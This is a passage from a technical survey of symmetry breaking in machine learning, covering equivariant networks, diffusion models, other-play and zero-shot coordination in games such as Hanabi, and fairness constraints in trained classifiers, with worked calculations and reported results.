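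A nearly symmetric input is also difficult. If a network's output changes at most *k* times as fast as its input, equivariance implies

‖ρ(g)f(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖gx − x‖

If the input shape is almost a square, with a corner at (1.01, 0.99), and *g* swaps the two coordinates, the swap moves this corner by 0.028. If the output is a wide rectangle with a corner at (1.5, 0.5), the swap moves that corner by 1.41, so *k* must be at least 50. An equivariant network can produce this rectangle, but only by magnifying tiny differences at least fiftyfold.

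The most obvious remedy is to add random noise to the input. A little noise makes the square asymmetric, and an equivariant network can then return either rectangle. But the network has to be very sensitive to use a small amount of noise, and a large amount may obscure the input.

### Relaxed equivariance

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose to change the requirement on the network instead. Under *relaxed equivariance*, for every input *x* and transformation g₁,

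f(g₁x) = g₂f(x), where g₂ = g₁h for some *h* that leaves *x* unchanged

Here g₂f(x) denotes the transformed output. If the square turns by 30°, the network may return either rectangle turned by 30°, but not one turned by 50°. For an input with no symmetry, *h* can only be "do nothing", and the rule becomes ordinary equivariance. The requirement is therefore weaker than equivariance only for symmetric inputs, where Curie's principle is a problem. Relaxed group convolution has a similar name, but it can break the symmetry for any input.

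Relaxed equivariance has a probabilistic justification. Suppose the data are symmetric and, for each input, applying the input's isotropy group to one answer gives exactly the set of most likely answers. Then any rule that picks one of the most likely answers for each input satisfies relaxed equivariance.

The user gets one answer, in an orientation that fits the input, and there is no mechanism for producing the others. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh derive a condition that makes a linear layer obey the rule, but they report no experiments and note that solving the condition could take a lot of computation for large groups.

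### Symmetry-breaking sets

Xie and Smidt keep the equivariant network but give it a second input, an object drawn at random from a *symmetry-breaking set*. In the simplest version, each object in the set shares no symmetry with the original input. Each object leads the network to one of the possible answers.

Choosing the set takes care, as their example of picking one of a triangular prism's six corners shows. One could use six arrows, each pointing from the axis towards a corner of the triangle and also up or down. Turning the prism by 180° about its axis leaves its symmetry group unchanged, but the old arrows now point at the middles of the triangle's edges instead of its corners. A rule that chooses the set from the symmetry group alone would give the same arrows in both positions, so equivariance would fail because the arrows would not turn with the prism.

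The remedy is to require that the set stays the same under every transformation that leaves the symmetry group as a whole unchanged (these transformations form the group's normaliser). For the prism, the six unit arrows parallel to the triangle's edges meet this condition, matching the number of corners. After training on only one arrow and its corner, the network produced the other five corners from the other five arrows, because equivariance fixes those answers.

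A perfect match between objects and answers is not always possible. Xie and Smidt prove that for rotations in a plane, any set that fully breaks the symmetry and depends only on the input's symmetry group must contain infinitely many objects for each answer. A square, for example, has the same four rotational symmetries whatever angle it is turned to, so the set must also stay the same under every rotation. The method can therefore do no better than noise for rotations in a plane.

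If the answer keeps some of the input's symmetry, the extra input can be more symmetric too. Barium titanate is cubic at high temperature, but below 403 K (about 130°C) it distorts along one of its axes. It can distort in six equally good directions, and the extra input is an arrow along one of them. The network left the titanium–oxygen–titanium angles at 180° without the arrow, but changed two of the three to 171.80° when given it, exactly as in the target structure.

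In another test, the network had to deform an octagon into one of four rectangles. For each extra input, two of the rectangles had compatible symmetries and two did not. The training loss counted only the error for the closest rectangle, so any of the four could serve as the target. Training still moved the network toward an incompatible rectangle in about 30% of 200 random starts, compared with 50% for a random choice. In those cases Curie's principle applies again, and the result is a square. The correct extra input therefore makes a right answer possible, but training does not always find it. These experiments are small demonstrations. The method also requires knowing the symmetries of the inputs and, for partial breaking, those of the answers.

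### Sampling an answer at random

*Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that doesn't need to identify the input's symmetries. It uses the example of a network that has to convert benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms that looks the same after every 60° turn, into dichlorobenzene. Replacing two hydrogen atoms with chlorine breaks the sixfold symmetry.

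Their method, SymPE, works in three steps:

1. Find a rotation that carries a standard benzene ring to the position of the input ring. If the input is tilted by 30°, then 30°, 90°, 150° and so on up to 330° all work. Choose one of the six at random.
2. Apply this rotation to a vector that the network has learned, and add the result to the input. It acts as an arrow that singles out one direction.
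3. Run an ordinary equivariant network on the ring and the arrow together.

Each run can return a molecule with less symmetry than the ring. Rotating the input by 10° rotates the distribution of outputs by 10°, so the distribution is equivariant even though single outputs are not. The distribution of networks in an ensemble is equivariant in much the same way.

The method rests on a theorem about networks that receive the input, the randomly chosen transformation and an independent random number. If such a network is equivariant when the input and the transformation change together, it produces an equivariant distribution. Under mild technical conditions, every equivariant distribution can be produced this way. If the network receives the random number but not the transformation, a similar theorem holds only if no input is symmetric.

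SymPE avoids the infinite sets of Xie and Smidt because it uses the input's position as well as its symmetry group. It therefore needs a standard position for every input. Xie and Smidt warn that this can be hard to define for complicated inputs and can make the output jump when the input changes slightly. For graphs, there is probably no fast general way to compute a standard order of the nodes, so SymPE draws the transformation from a wider range than necessary, which still gives an equivariant distribution.

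Graph generation shows why a model may need to coordinate the parts of its answer. Suppose a model has to join four identical, unconnected nodes into a ring, using four of the six possible links. Equivariance forces it to give all six links the same probability. If it decides on each link independently, a ring is most likely when that probability is 2/3, but even then it gets one only 3 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² ≈ 6.6% of the time. If each node has a random label, the model can use the labels to choose one of the three possible rings, so that it always produces a ring and all three are equally likely.

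Lawrence and colleagues tested SymPE on DiGress, a model that generates graphs by gradually removing noise. They measured performance by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to real graphs.

| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| DiGress | 129.7 |
| DiGress with added noise | 126.5 |
| DiGress with SymPE | 30.3 |

Noise also breaks the symmetry but barely helped, so the form of the extra input evidently matters a lot. The score measures how well the model fits real graphs, not the quality of the graphs it generates.

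Vadgama et al. (2025), in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, later gave networks a similar input, a reference frame that specifies the object's orientation. This consistently improved performance across other tasks, including segmentation, regression and generation. The frame is given rather than drawn at random, so it can also carry real information, as the upright position does for the furniture in ModelNet40.

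Honoré, Carballo-Castro and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching*. They started from an equivariant graph generator and used position labels to loosen its symmetry by an adjustable amount during training. This sped up early learning but encouraged the model to find shortcuts. A network can also memorise the labels that help it choose between equivalent answers.

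### How a diffusion model chooses

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and remove it step by step, as AlphaFold 3 does with atom positions. The initial noise isn't biased toward any particular picture, but each run ends with one. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) asked when during this process the picture is determined.

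Their simplest dataset has two equally likely values, y = 1 and y = −1, and its symmetry is the change of sign. During training, the model sees noisy versions

x = θy + √(1 − θ²) × noise

where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The signal coefficient θ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean data) as the model generates a sample. Write v = 1 − θ² for the variance of the noise that remains. The density of *x* is then a sum of two bell curves centred on θ and −θ, and the slope of its logarithm, known as the score, is

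s(x) = (θ tanh(θx/v) − x)/v

A standard sampler moves *x* with a drift proportional to x/2 + s(x) and adds fresh noise at every step. At x = 0 the drift is zero, as Curie's principle requires. What matters is whether the drift pulls a sample that is slightly off centre back to 0 or pushes it away. For small *x*, tanh(θx/v) is about θx/v, so the drift is about *mx*, with

m = 1/2 − 1/v + θ²/v²

Early on, *m* is negative and the centre is stable. It loses its stability when m = 0. Multiplying by 2v² and inserting v = 1 − θ² gives

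θ⁴ + 2θ² − 1 = 0

The positive solution is θ² = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, or θ ≈ 0.644, which matches the paper. After this moment, two stable points appear, one on either side of the centre. They lie at about ±0.70 when θ = 0.7 and ±0.95 when θ = 0.8, and they reach the data values ±1 at the end. The drift is still symmetric, but almost every sample now moves to one side or the other.

For this dataset, the choice is more gradual than Raya and Ambrogioni's conclusion suggests. They conclude that the outcome depends almost entirely on the noise around the critical moment. A sample at position *x* ends at +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2θx/v)). At x = θ, this probability is 55% when θ = 0.3, 80% at the critical moment and 99.98% when θ = 0.9.

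The critical value of 0.414 depends on the sampler as well as the data. The density of *x* develops two peaks only when θ² exceeds 1/2. A deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, has a drift proportional to x + s(x). Near the centre this equals (θ⁴/v²)x, which always points outwards, so the centre is unstable from the beginning and the sign of the initial noise decides the outcome.

With more dimensions, a model can make several choices at different times. Suppose that the data points average to zero and all have the same length. Repeating the calculation for a principal direction of the data, along which the variance is λ, gives the critical value

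θ² = √(λ² + 1) − λ

This value is 0.414 for λ = 1 but only 0.05 for λ = 10, so the directions in which the data vary most become unstable first. Raya and Ambrogioni prove a less detailed result for such data. They use the sum of the curvatures in all directions to show that at least one direction has become unstable by the time θ² reaches the formula's value for the average variance.

### Late starts in image models

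Raya and Ambrogioni looked for the same behaviour in models trained on small images of digits, faces and everyday objects. If nothing important happens before the critical moment, a model should be able to skip the early steps, so they started the process later and later, each time from ordinary Gaussian noise. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for a closer match. The FID stayed roughly constant up to a certain starting time and then worsened sharply.

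They used this to speed up generation by starting late in the denoising process, from Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real images noised to that level. The table gives the FID for a five-step sampler that adds fresh noise.

| Dataset | Ordinary start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.82 | 42.46 |
| Faces, 32 × 32 pixels | 40.92 | 14.79 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels | 48.38 | 31.24 |
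| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 99.99 | 75.11 |

The improvement is large, but it is only indirect evidence for a loss of stability. Deterministic samplers also benefited from a late start, although in the two-point example their centre is never stable. Some of the gain probably comes from concentrating the few available steps in the period when the image takes shape. Raya and Ambrogioni also chose the starting time by trying several and keeping the best.

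For more direct evidence, they took pairs of generated images and calculated the energy landscape along a curve between the two. The slope of this landscape gives the drift. It had one valley early in the process and two later, but this split came well after late starts began to harm the FID. They suggest that an early transition changes the overall course of generation, while later ones decide between individual images. This fits the formula above, where different directions become unstable at different times. Still, no exact symmetry exchanges two photographs of faces, so "symmetry breaking" describes the two-point dataset more literally than the image models.

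The starting time can also affect which kinds of images appear. With five steps of a deterministic sampler, a model trained on celebrity faces produced a higher share of white faces than its training data had. Starting late made the generated faces more diverse, according to software that estimates race from a picture. Raya and Ambrogioni attribute the greater diversity to better sampling of the period when small random differences grow into different faces.

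## Agents trained with copies of themselves

When a symmetric problem has several equally good answers, a model can pick one at random. This stops working when two agents must choose separately and succeed only if their choices match.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

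Researchers usually train agents for such games by self-play. One algorithm controls both players, plays many games and adjusts both players' policies (the probability of each action in each situation) to raise the shared reward. The more often one player pulls a lever, the more the other gains by pulling it too, so a small random preference for one lever grows until both players always pull it. They get the best result by both pulling any one of the 1.0 levers, and the random start determines which one they settle on.

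A perfectly optimised self-play player always pulls one of the nine 1.0 levers, so two players from different training runs match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9 lever, which each could identify from the rules alone because no other lever has the same reward.

Choosing the 0.9 lever assumes that the players share no names or positions for the levers, which people often use to coordinate, and that the stranger reasons the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pull a 1.0 lever at random. That earns only 0.11 on average, but the 0.9 lever would earn nothing.

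### Why averaging the best policies fails

The symmetry group consists of the 9! = 362,880 ways to reorder the 1.0 levers. The game is exactly symmetric under these reorderings, and a random start favours no lever on average, so the symmetry breaking is spontaneous. The nine best policies form a single orbit.

If both players use the same probabilities, with p₀ for the 0.9 lever and p₁ to p₉ for the others, their expected reward is

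R = 0.9p₀² + p₁² + … + p₉²

Averaging the nine best policies gives a policy that pulls each 1.0 lever with probability 1/9. This policy is symmetric, but two players who use it earn only 9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11 on average. Averaging equally good solutions never makes the result worse when the loss is convex, but here the reward is convex, so averaging never makes it better. Like the square-root penalty in the thermometer model, the objective favors committing to one of the equally good solutions.

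### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, averages over the symmetry before optimising instead of afterwards. It maximises

J_OP(π) = average over *g* of J(π₁, gπ₂)

where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and *g* runs over the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Each training game works as follows:

1. Draw a random relabelling for each player separately.
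2. Show each player the game under its own labels.
3. Translate the chosen actions back into the original game and calculate the reward.
4. Update the policies with any ordinary reinforcement learning method.

If lever 3 pays 1.0, two players who follow the rule "pull lever 3" now pull different levers in eight games out of nine. The relabellings have to be independent, because if both players received the same new labels, as in ordinary data augmentation, the rule would still work every time.

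Hu and colleagues prove that J_OP equals the expected reward of two players who each follow the orbit average of their policy. If both policies pull the 0.9 lever with probability *p*, this is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The best value is 0.9, at p = 1. A spurious optimum at p = 0 has a value of 0.11, because the 0.9 lever is the better choice only if the partner pulls it more than about 11% of the time. Gradient methods could get stuck there, but in an experiment with 30 random seeds, other-play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with new partners. Self-play agents scored 1.0 in training but failed with new partners.

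### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they try to play the cards of each colour in ascending order. They can give a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. A perfect game scores 25, and a third misplayed card ends the game, normally with a score of 0.

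Agents can give hints extra meanings by convention. One self-play agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Permuting the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so other-play can use 120 symmetries.

Hu and colleagues started from a strong self-play method, the simplified action decoder (SAD). They also tested a version with the extra training task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable. For each method, they trained 12 agents with different seeds and network designs, then paired agents from different runs, a test known as cross-play.

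| Training | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, card prediction and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores barely differ, so they can't be used to detect the problem. Other-play helps a great deal, but card prediction alone helps more, even though it doesn't use the colour symmetry. Many harmful conventions evidently don't depend on particular colours. One other-play agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which is symmetric under permutations of the colours but still impossible for a stranger to guess.

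Other-play agents are not exactly equivariant either. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, averaged each trained agent's network over ten of the colour permutations. This would not change an equivariant agent, but it raised the other-play agents' cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48. The plain SAD agents' score rose only from 2.52 to 3.61. Muglich and colleagues explain that averaging a policy that acts very differently under each permutation produces nearly random play, much as it does with the levers.

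Cross-play between runs of the same program might overstate how well agents would work with another developer's agents. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 implementations of other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The implementations differed only in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, so the test does not cover developers who understand the method differently.

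### Human partners

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Pairs with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost 45% of games through misplayed cards. Pairs with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost 85% of games this way. Unlike in the table, players kept their points after such losses. Different people played the same deck with the two agents, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

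The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004), though the study is small and used only one agent of each kind. The self-play agent scored well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so high cross-play scores don't guarantee good results with people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that self-play and cross-play scores were also at best moderate predictors of which Hanabi agents people preferred. Even the score a person achieved with an agent was only a weak predictor.

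### Several best policies under other-play

Hu and colleagues' proof that other-play is the best method for playing with strangers assumes that the other-play objective has only one best policy. Treutlein and colleagues show that this assumption can fail, using a game in which two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 for a round if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

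Under other-play, both players have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their lever or both switching to the other one. If they do not match, they choose at random again. Either policy earns 0.5 on average, because half of the games start with a match, which guarantees a reward of 1 in the second round, and all other rewards average to zero. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they fail to match in the second round after every initial match and earn −0.5 on average. Relabelling the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch", so other-play cannot rule out either policy.

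Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several policies with other-play, scores them with a fixed function and deploys the one with the highest score. They use a neural network with random weights as the function, and all developers share the same weights. A program first replaces every label in the record of a game with its order of first appearance, so the network's score doesn't depend on the labels. They prove that this method is optimal for players who share an algorithm but no labels. In experiments with up to 32 policies to choose from, it came close to the best possible cross-play reward.

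Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless call the solution unsatisfactory, because a shared random function is an arbitrary convention, which the method was supposed to avoid. A preference for simple policies would be a more natural tie-breaker and could favour "repeat". In some games, though, every policy that is best under other-play seems arbitrary. They propose letting developers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that this boundary is vague.

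### Finding the symmetries

Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which may be unknown or take too long to compute. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead use self-play agents to learn transformations that turn high-scoring policies into other high-scoring policies, whether or not the transformations leave the rules of the game unchanged. If two conventions earn the same total reward in different ways, swapping them is not a symmetry of the game, but an unfamiliar partner is just as likely to have learned either one.

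In the Hanabi experiment, each developer trained six self-play policies and drew 64 random swaps of two actions. For each swap, a network learned to change the observations so that the transformed policies still scored well. Other-play then used the 11 best transformations. The average cross-play score was 21.64, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for self-play. The learned transformations probably did better than the true symmetries because they covered more of the conventions a partner might use.

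The method does not solve the two-lever game, where no relabelling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". It also depends on which self-play policies the developer trains. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, it raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28. The agents became more compatible largely by giving up conventions that had worked very well.

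### Making the best policy unique

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need to be given the game's symmetries. Many training methods add a small bonus for entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability over more actions. This bonus is strictly concave, so in a one-round game, a large enough bonus makes the whole objective strictly concave. The objective then has only one maximum, which must be symmetric. The paper proves a similar result for games with many rounds if the policy is a table of probabilities and training follows the exact update direction. After training, the agents always take their most probable action.

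In two-player Hanabi, a standard algorithm with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a coefficient of 0.05, it scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. That cross-play score is higher than any above, so part of the advantage of specialised methods may have come from comparing them with poorly tuned self-play.

The method works when the right action already does well with a nearly random partner. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, two risky actions give a reward of 2 if the players choose the same one and −2 if they choose different ones, while the reward is 1 if either player chooses the safe action. With a random partner, a risky action gives 1/3 on average and the safe action gives 1, so a strong bonus leads both players to the safe action.

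The same method fails in the lever game. With a random partner, each 1.0 lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. Once the bonus is strong enough to make the best policy unique, that policy slightly favours the nine 1.0 levers but chooses equally among them, so separately trained agents again average 0.11. Forkel and colleagues found a similar problem in Yokai, where agents became compatible only when the bonus was too strong for them to learn much.

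### When nothing singles out a choice

If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, no symmetric policy could have an expected reward above 0.1 in a single round. Players can do better only if they receive a signal during the game. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* by showing each agent where its partner is "looking".

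The test is a game in which two agents have to pick the same card out of five. Each agent sees the cards in its own random order and colours, and they have seven steps before the final choice. Each agent's network has an attention map, which shows how strongly it weighs each part of the picture. The method, called MATE, translates this map into the partner's layout and passes it to the partner at every step. Training also rewards an agent for attending to the objects that its partner will attend to next.

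MATE agents picked the same card in 87% of games in self-play and 82% in cross-play. Other-play agents stayed at chance, 20%, in both, and could not have done better because they received no information about each other. A more informative comparison is with a version that had shared attention maps but no training to focus on objects, which also stayed at chance. Without other-play, the agents coordinated perfectly in self-play but were at chance in cross-play.

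The agents still break the symmetry between the cards, but they do it anew in each game and in view of each other. The improvement was smaller in Overcooked V2, where agents often could not see the same area. MATE scored 132 in cross-play, while other-play scored 117 with a standard error of 11. MATE requires software that detects relevant objects during training, and partners that share their attention maps. Benintendi and colleagues have not tested it with people.

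### Words as labels

Language models do share labels, since they read a description of the game in words. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether this helps. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without penalty, or she can remove a wall, at a penalty of 5, so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, so strangers should remove the wall and earn a guaranteed 5 points.

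Pairs of different models often earned much less. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog and called that the natural convention. Although the rewards are symmetric, the words are not, and the two models broke the tie differently. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue" also changed how often models removed the wall. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy lowered how often it removed the wall from about 75% to 5%. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal gave Bob no information.

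Newer models are not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both players the same written principles for coordinating with strangers did help, and they then consistently chose the safe 5. Like other-play, this method relies on an agreement about how to choose, but not about what the light means.

### Joining an existing convention

The methods so far try to prevent arbitrary conventions, but an agent may also meet partners who already have them. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that human Hanabi players have implicit conventions. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides artificial partners that imitate human play, so that tests with human-like partners can be repeated.

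*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses relabelling to train an agent that can adapt to whatever convention its partner follows. The training partners keep their fixed conventions, but the agent sees each game under new labels. A partner who always pulls lever 3 can then look like one who always pulls lever 7, so the agent has to work out which convention its partner is using.

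In a two-round game with ten equal levers, the agent's five training partners each always pulled a different lever. Without relabelling, the agent learned to copy these five levers in the second round but failed with the other five, and earned 0.6 on average over all ten. With relabelling, it earned 1.1, the highest possible average, because the first round is a one-in-ten guess. In Hanabi, relabelling raised the average score of an agent trained with six SAD agents from 13.09 to 15.40 when it played with unfamiliar SAD agents.

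The Hanabi agents achieved this partly by giving fewer colour hints, because they could not predict how a new partner would react. That made them worse partners for agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages hidden meanings. Those agents take colour hints literally and need them to decide which cards to play.

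## Fairness constraints in trained classifiers

Classifiers help decide who gets a job, a loan or a medical test, and designers often want these decisions not to depend on attributes such as sex or race. The designers therefore intend a symmetry that the training data may lack.

### Equal treatment and equal rates

A classifier is flip-invariant if, for each person, its output stays the same when the sensitive attribute changes and everything else about the person stays fixed. When the attribute has two values, flipping it and leaving it unchanged form a two-element group, as with mirroring, so flip invariance is a symmetry in the strict sense.

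Other fairness requirements compare averages between groups. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. Equality of opportunity requires this only among people whose correct label is positive. Equalised odds also requires it among people whose correct label is negative.

A classifier can satisfy one kind of requirement without the other. Suppose an employer considers two rules for four job applicants. One rule sets a single cut-off score of 6, and the other sets a cut-off of 7 for group A and 5 for group B.

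| Applicant | Group | Score | Single cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | 8 | hired | hired |
| Alan | A | 6 | hired | rejected |
| Beth | B | 6 | hired | hired |
| Ben | B | 4 | rejected | rejected |

The single cut-off is flip-invariant because it ignores the group, but it hires everyone in A and only half of B. The separate cut-offs hire half of each group, but Alan would get the job if he belonged to B, and Beth would lose it if she belonged to A. For these four people, a rule can meet both requirements only if it treats scores of 8 and 4 alike.

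The conflict arises because the two groups have different score distributions. If the distributions were the same, every flip-invariant rule based on the scores would satisfy demographic parity.

A flip-invariant model's decisions can still follow the attribute closely. If nearly everyone in group A, and almost no one else, lives in one district, a rule that hires only from that district almost reproduces the group split without using group membership. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, note that removing sensitive features usually does not produce equal opportunity, because other features correlate with them.

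### A penalty on flips

Flip invariance is easy to impose on a simple model. Singh (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation*, trained logistic regression to predict who gets a job in four artificial datasets of 2,000 people each. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The features were age, experience, education, skill, gender and race, and one dataset also had six irrelevant features. Singh biased the labels by giving gender and race a direct effect on hiring.

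The training loss included a penalty on the squared change in the prediction when gender and race were flipped:

penalty = λ × average of (f(x) − f(Tx))²

Here T is the flip and λ is the penalty's strength. In a dataset with a mild bias, where education and skill also depended on gender, the penalty reduced the average change on test data by 93.2%. Across the four datasets, it reduced the change by more than 90% at best and lowered accuracy by about 5%. Accuracy here means agreement with biased labels, so a model that ignores the bias would probably lose some.

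Deleting the gender and race columns is a simpler way to make logistic regression exactly flip-invariant, because the model has this property only if its weights for both are zero.

The flip also changes both attributes at once, which can hide a bias. In the mildly biased data, gender adds 0.5 to the log-odds of being hired and race adds 0.375. For someone with gender coded 1 and race coded 0, flipping both replaces 0.5 with 0.375, a change of only 0.125. Flipping each attribute separately would reveal both effects.

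Singh acknowledges that the method does not cover effects that pass through correlated features. These effects can be large. In the dataset with the 93.2% reduction, a gender value of 1 raises education by 0.6 and skill by 8 on average, before Singh's limits on their range. With the hiring weights of 0.70 and 0.035, this adds 0.42 + 0.28 = 0.70 to the log-odds, which is more than the direct effect of 0.5 and would raise a 50% chance of being hired to 67%. A flip-invariant model can keep all of this indirect effect. Whether it should depends on whether the difference in education and skill is itself a result of discrimination, which can't be determined from the data.

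### Why a penalty can switch off

Equal rates are harder to impose, especially on overparameterised networks. Suppose training penalises the gap between two groups' false negative rates, the share of people with positive labels whom the classifier rejects. A large network can classify every training example correctly. Both rates are then zero on the training data, so the gap is zero and the penalty no longer affects the weights. The network can still make many more mistakes for one group on new data.

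Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, because it compares decisions, not errors. If 60% of men and 30% of women in the training data have positive labels, a network that fits the labels perfectly has a parity gap of 30 percentage points, so the penalty stays active.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, observed the switch-off in MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software. MinDiff penalises differences between two groups' score distributions among people with positive labels. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and ordinary networks fail to recognise blond hair far more often in men than in women.

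The researchers varied the network's width from 1 to 64 channels. At widths of about 11 and above, the network could fit all the training labels. At width 5, MinDiff reduced the test gap in false negative rates from 48.8 to 37.1 percentage points. At width 64, the gap went from 42.5 to 41.6, a change well within the variation between runs. An overparameterised network reached zero training loss after about 20,000 steps, and its training gap vanished at the same time.

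The remedy is to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Early stopping ends training sooner, and weight decay penalises large weights. Flooding replaces the ordinary loss L by |L − b| + b, where b is a small number. If b is 0.1 and L falls to 0.06, the new loss is 0.14, and gradient descent pushes L back up towards 0.1.

To compare the methods, Veldanda and colleagues gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to keep the gap to at most 10 percentage points, and then measured the test error.

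| Training | Error at width 5 | Error at width 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.36% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and weight decay (0.001) | 5.82% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff and flooding (b = 0.1) | 6.30% | 4.67% |

The large network benefited most. On Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, flooding helped little, while early stopping and weight decay worked well. As with Alan and Beth, the separate cut-offs equalise the rates by giving up flip invariance, a drawback that the errors do not reflect.

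### Fairness overfitting

A classifier can also satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, even if the penalty never switches off. This is called fairness overfitting. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues reported it in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), a year before the MinDiff study, in networks that detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

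| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the penalties can make a network less fair than no penalty at all. Their evidence is weak because the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them from women. If 15 women have a condition and the AUC is 0.8, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.07, as large as most of the gaps in the last column. On the roughly 45,000 validation images, which the networks also had not trained on, there was hardly any gap to correct.

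Their experiment on face recognition is more convincing. They trained networks on over 185,000 CelebA photographs and tested them on 1,000 people who were not in the training data. Women made up 56% of the people in the training data, yet the ordinary network recognised men more accurately (94.9%) than women (90.7%). The researchers then made training stricter for women by requiring a larger separation between the features of different women. The gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people in the training data, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on new people.

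They also trained a network to remove all information about gender from the features. A second network could identify gender with 97.4% accuracy before this and did no better than chance afterwards. The gap narrowed from 4.6 to 1.8 points when the method altered the men's features, but accuracy fell for both sexes. When it altered the women's features, the gap widened to 8.4 points.

Overfitting affects fairness more than accuracy because fairness gaps depend on small subgroups. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *FIFA* that, on CelebA, the difference between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalised odds as for classification error. They recommend larger margins for rare groups, so that those groups' training examples lie further from the boundary between the classes. Without a fairness constraint, their formula makes a class's margin proportional to n^(−1/4),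 where n is its number of examples, so a class with one-sixteenth as many examples gets twice the margin. For equalised odds, the formula also accounts for the sizes of the subgroups within each class.

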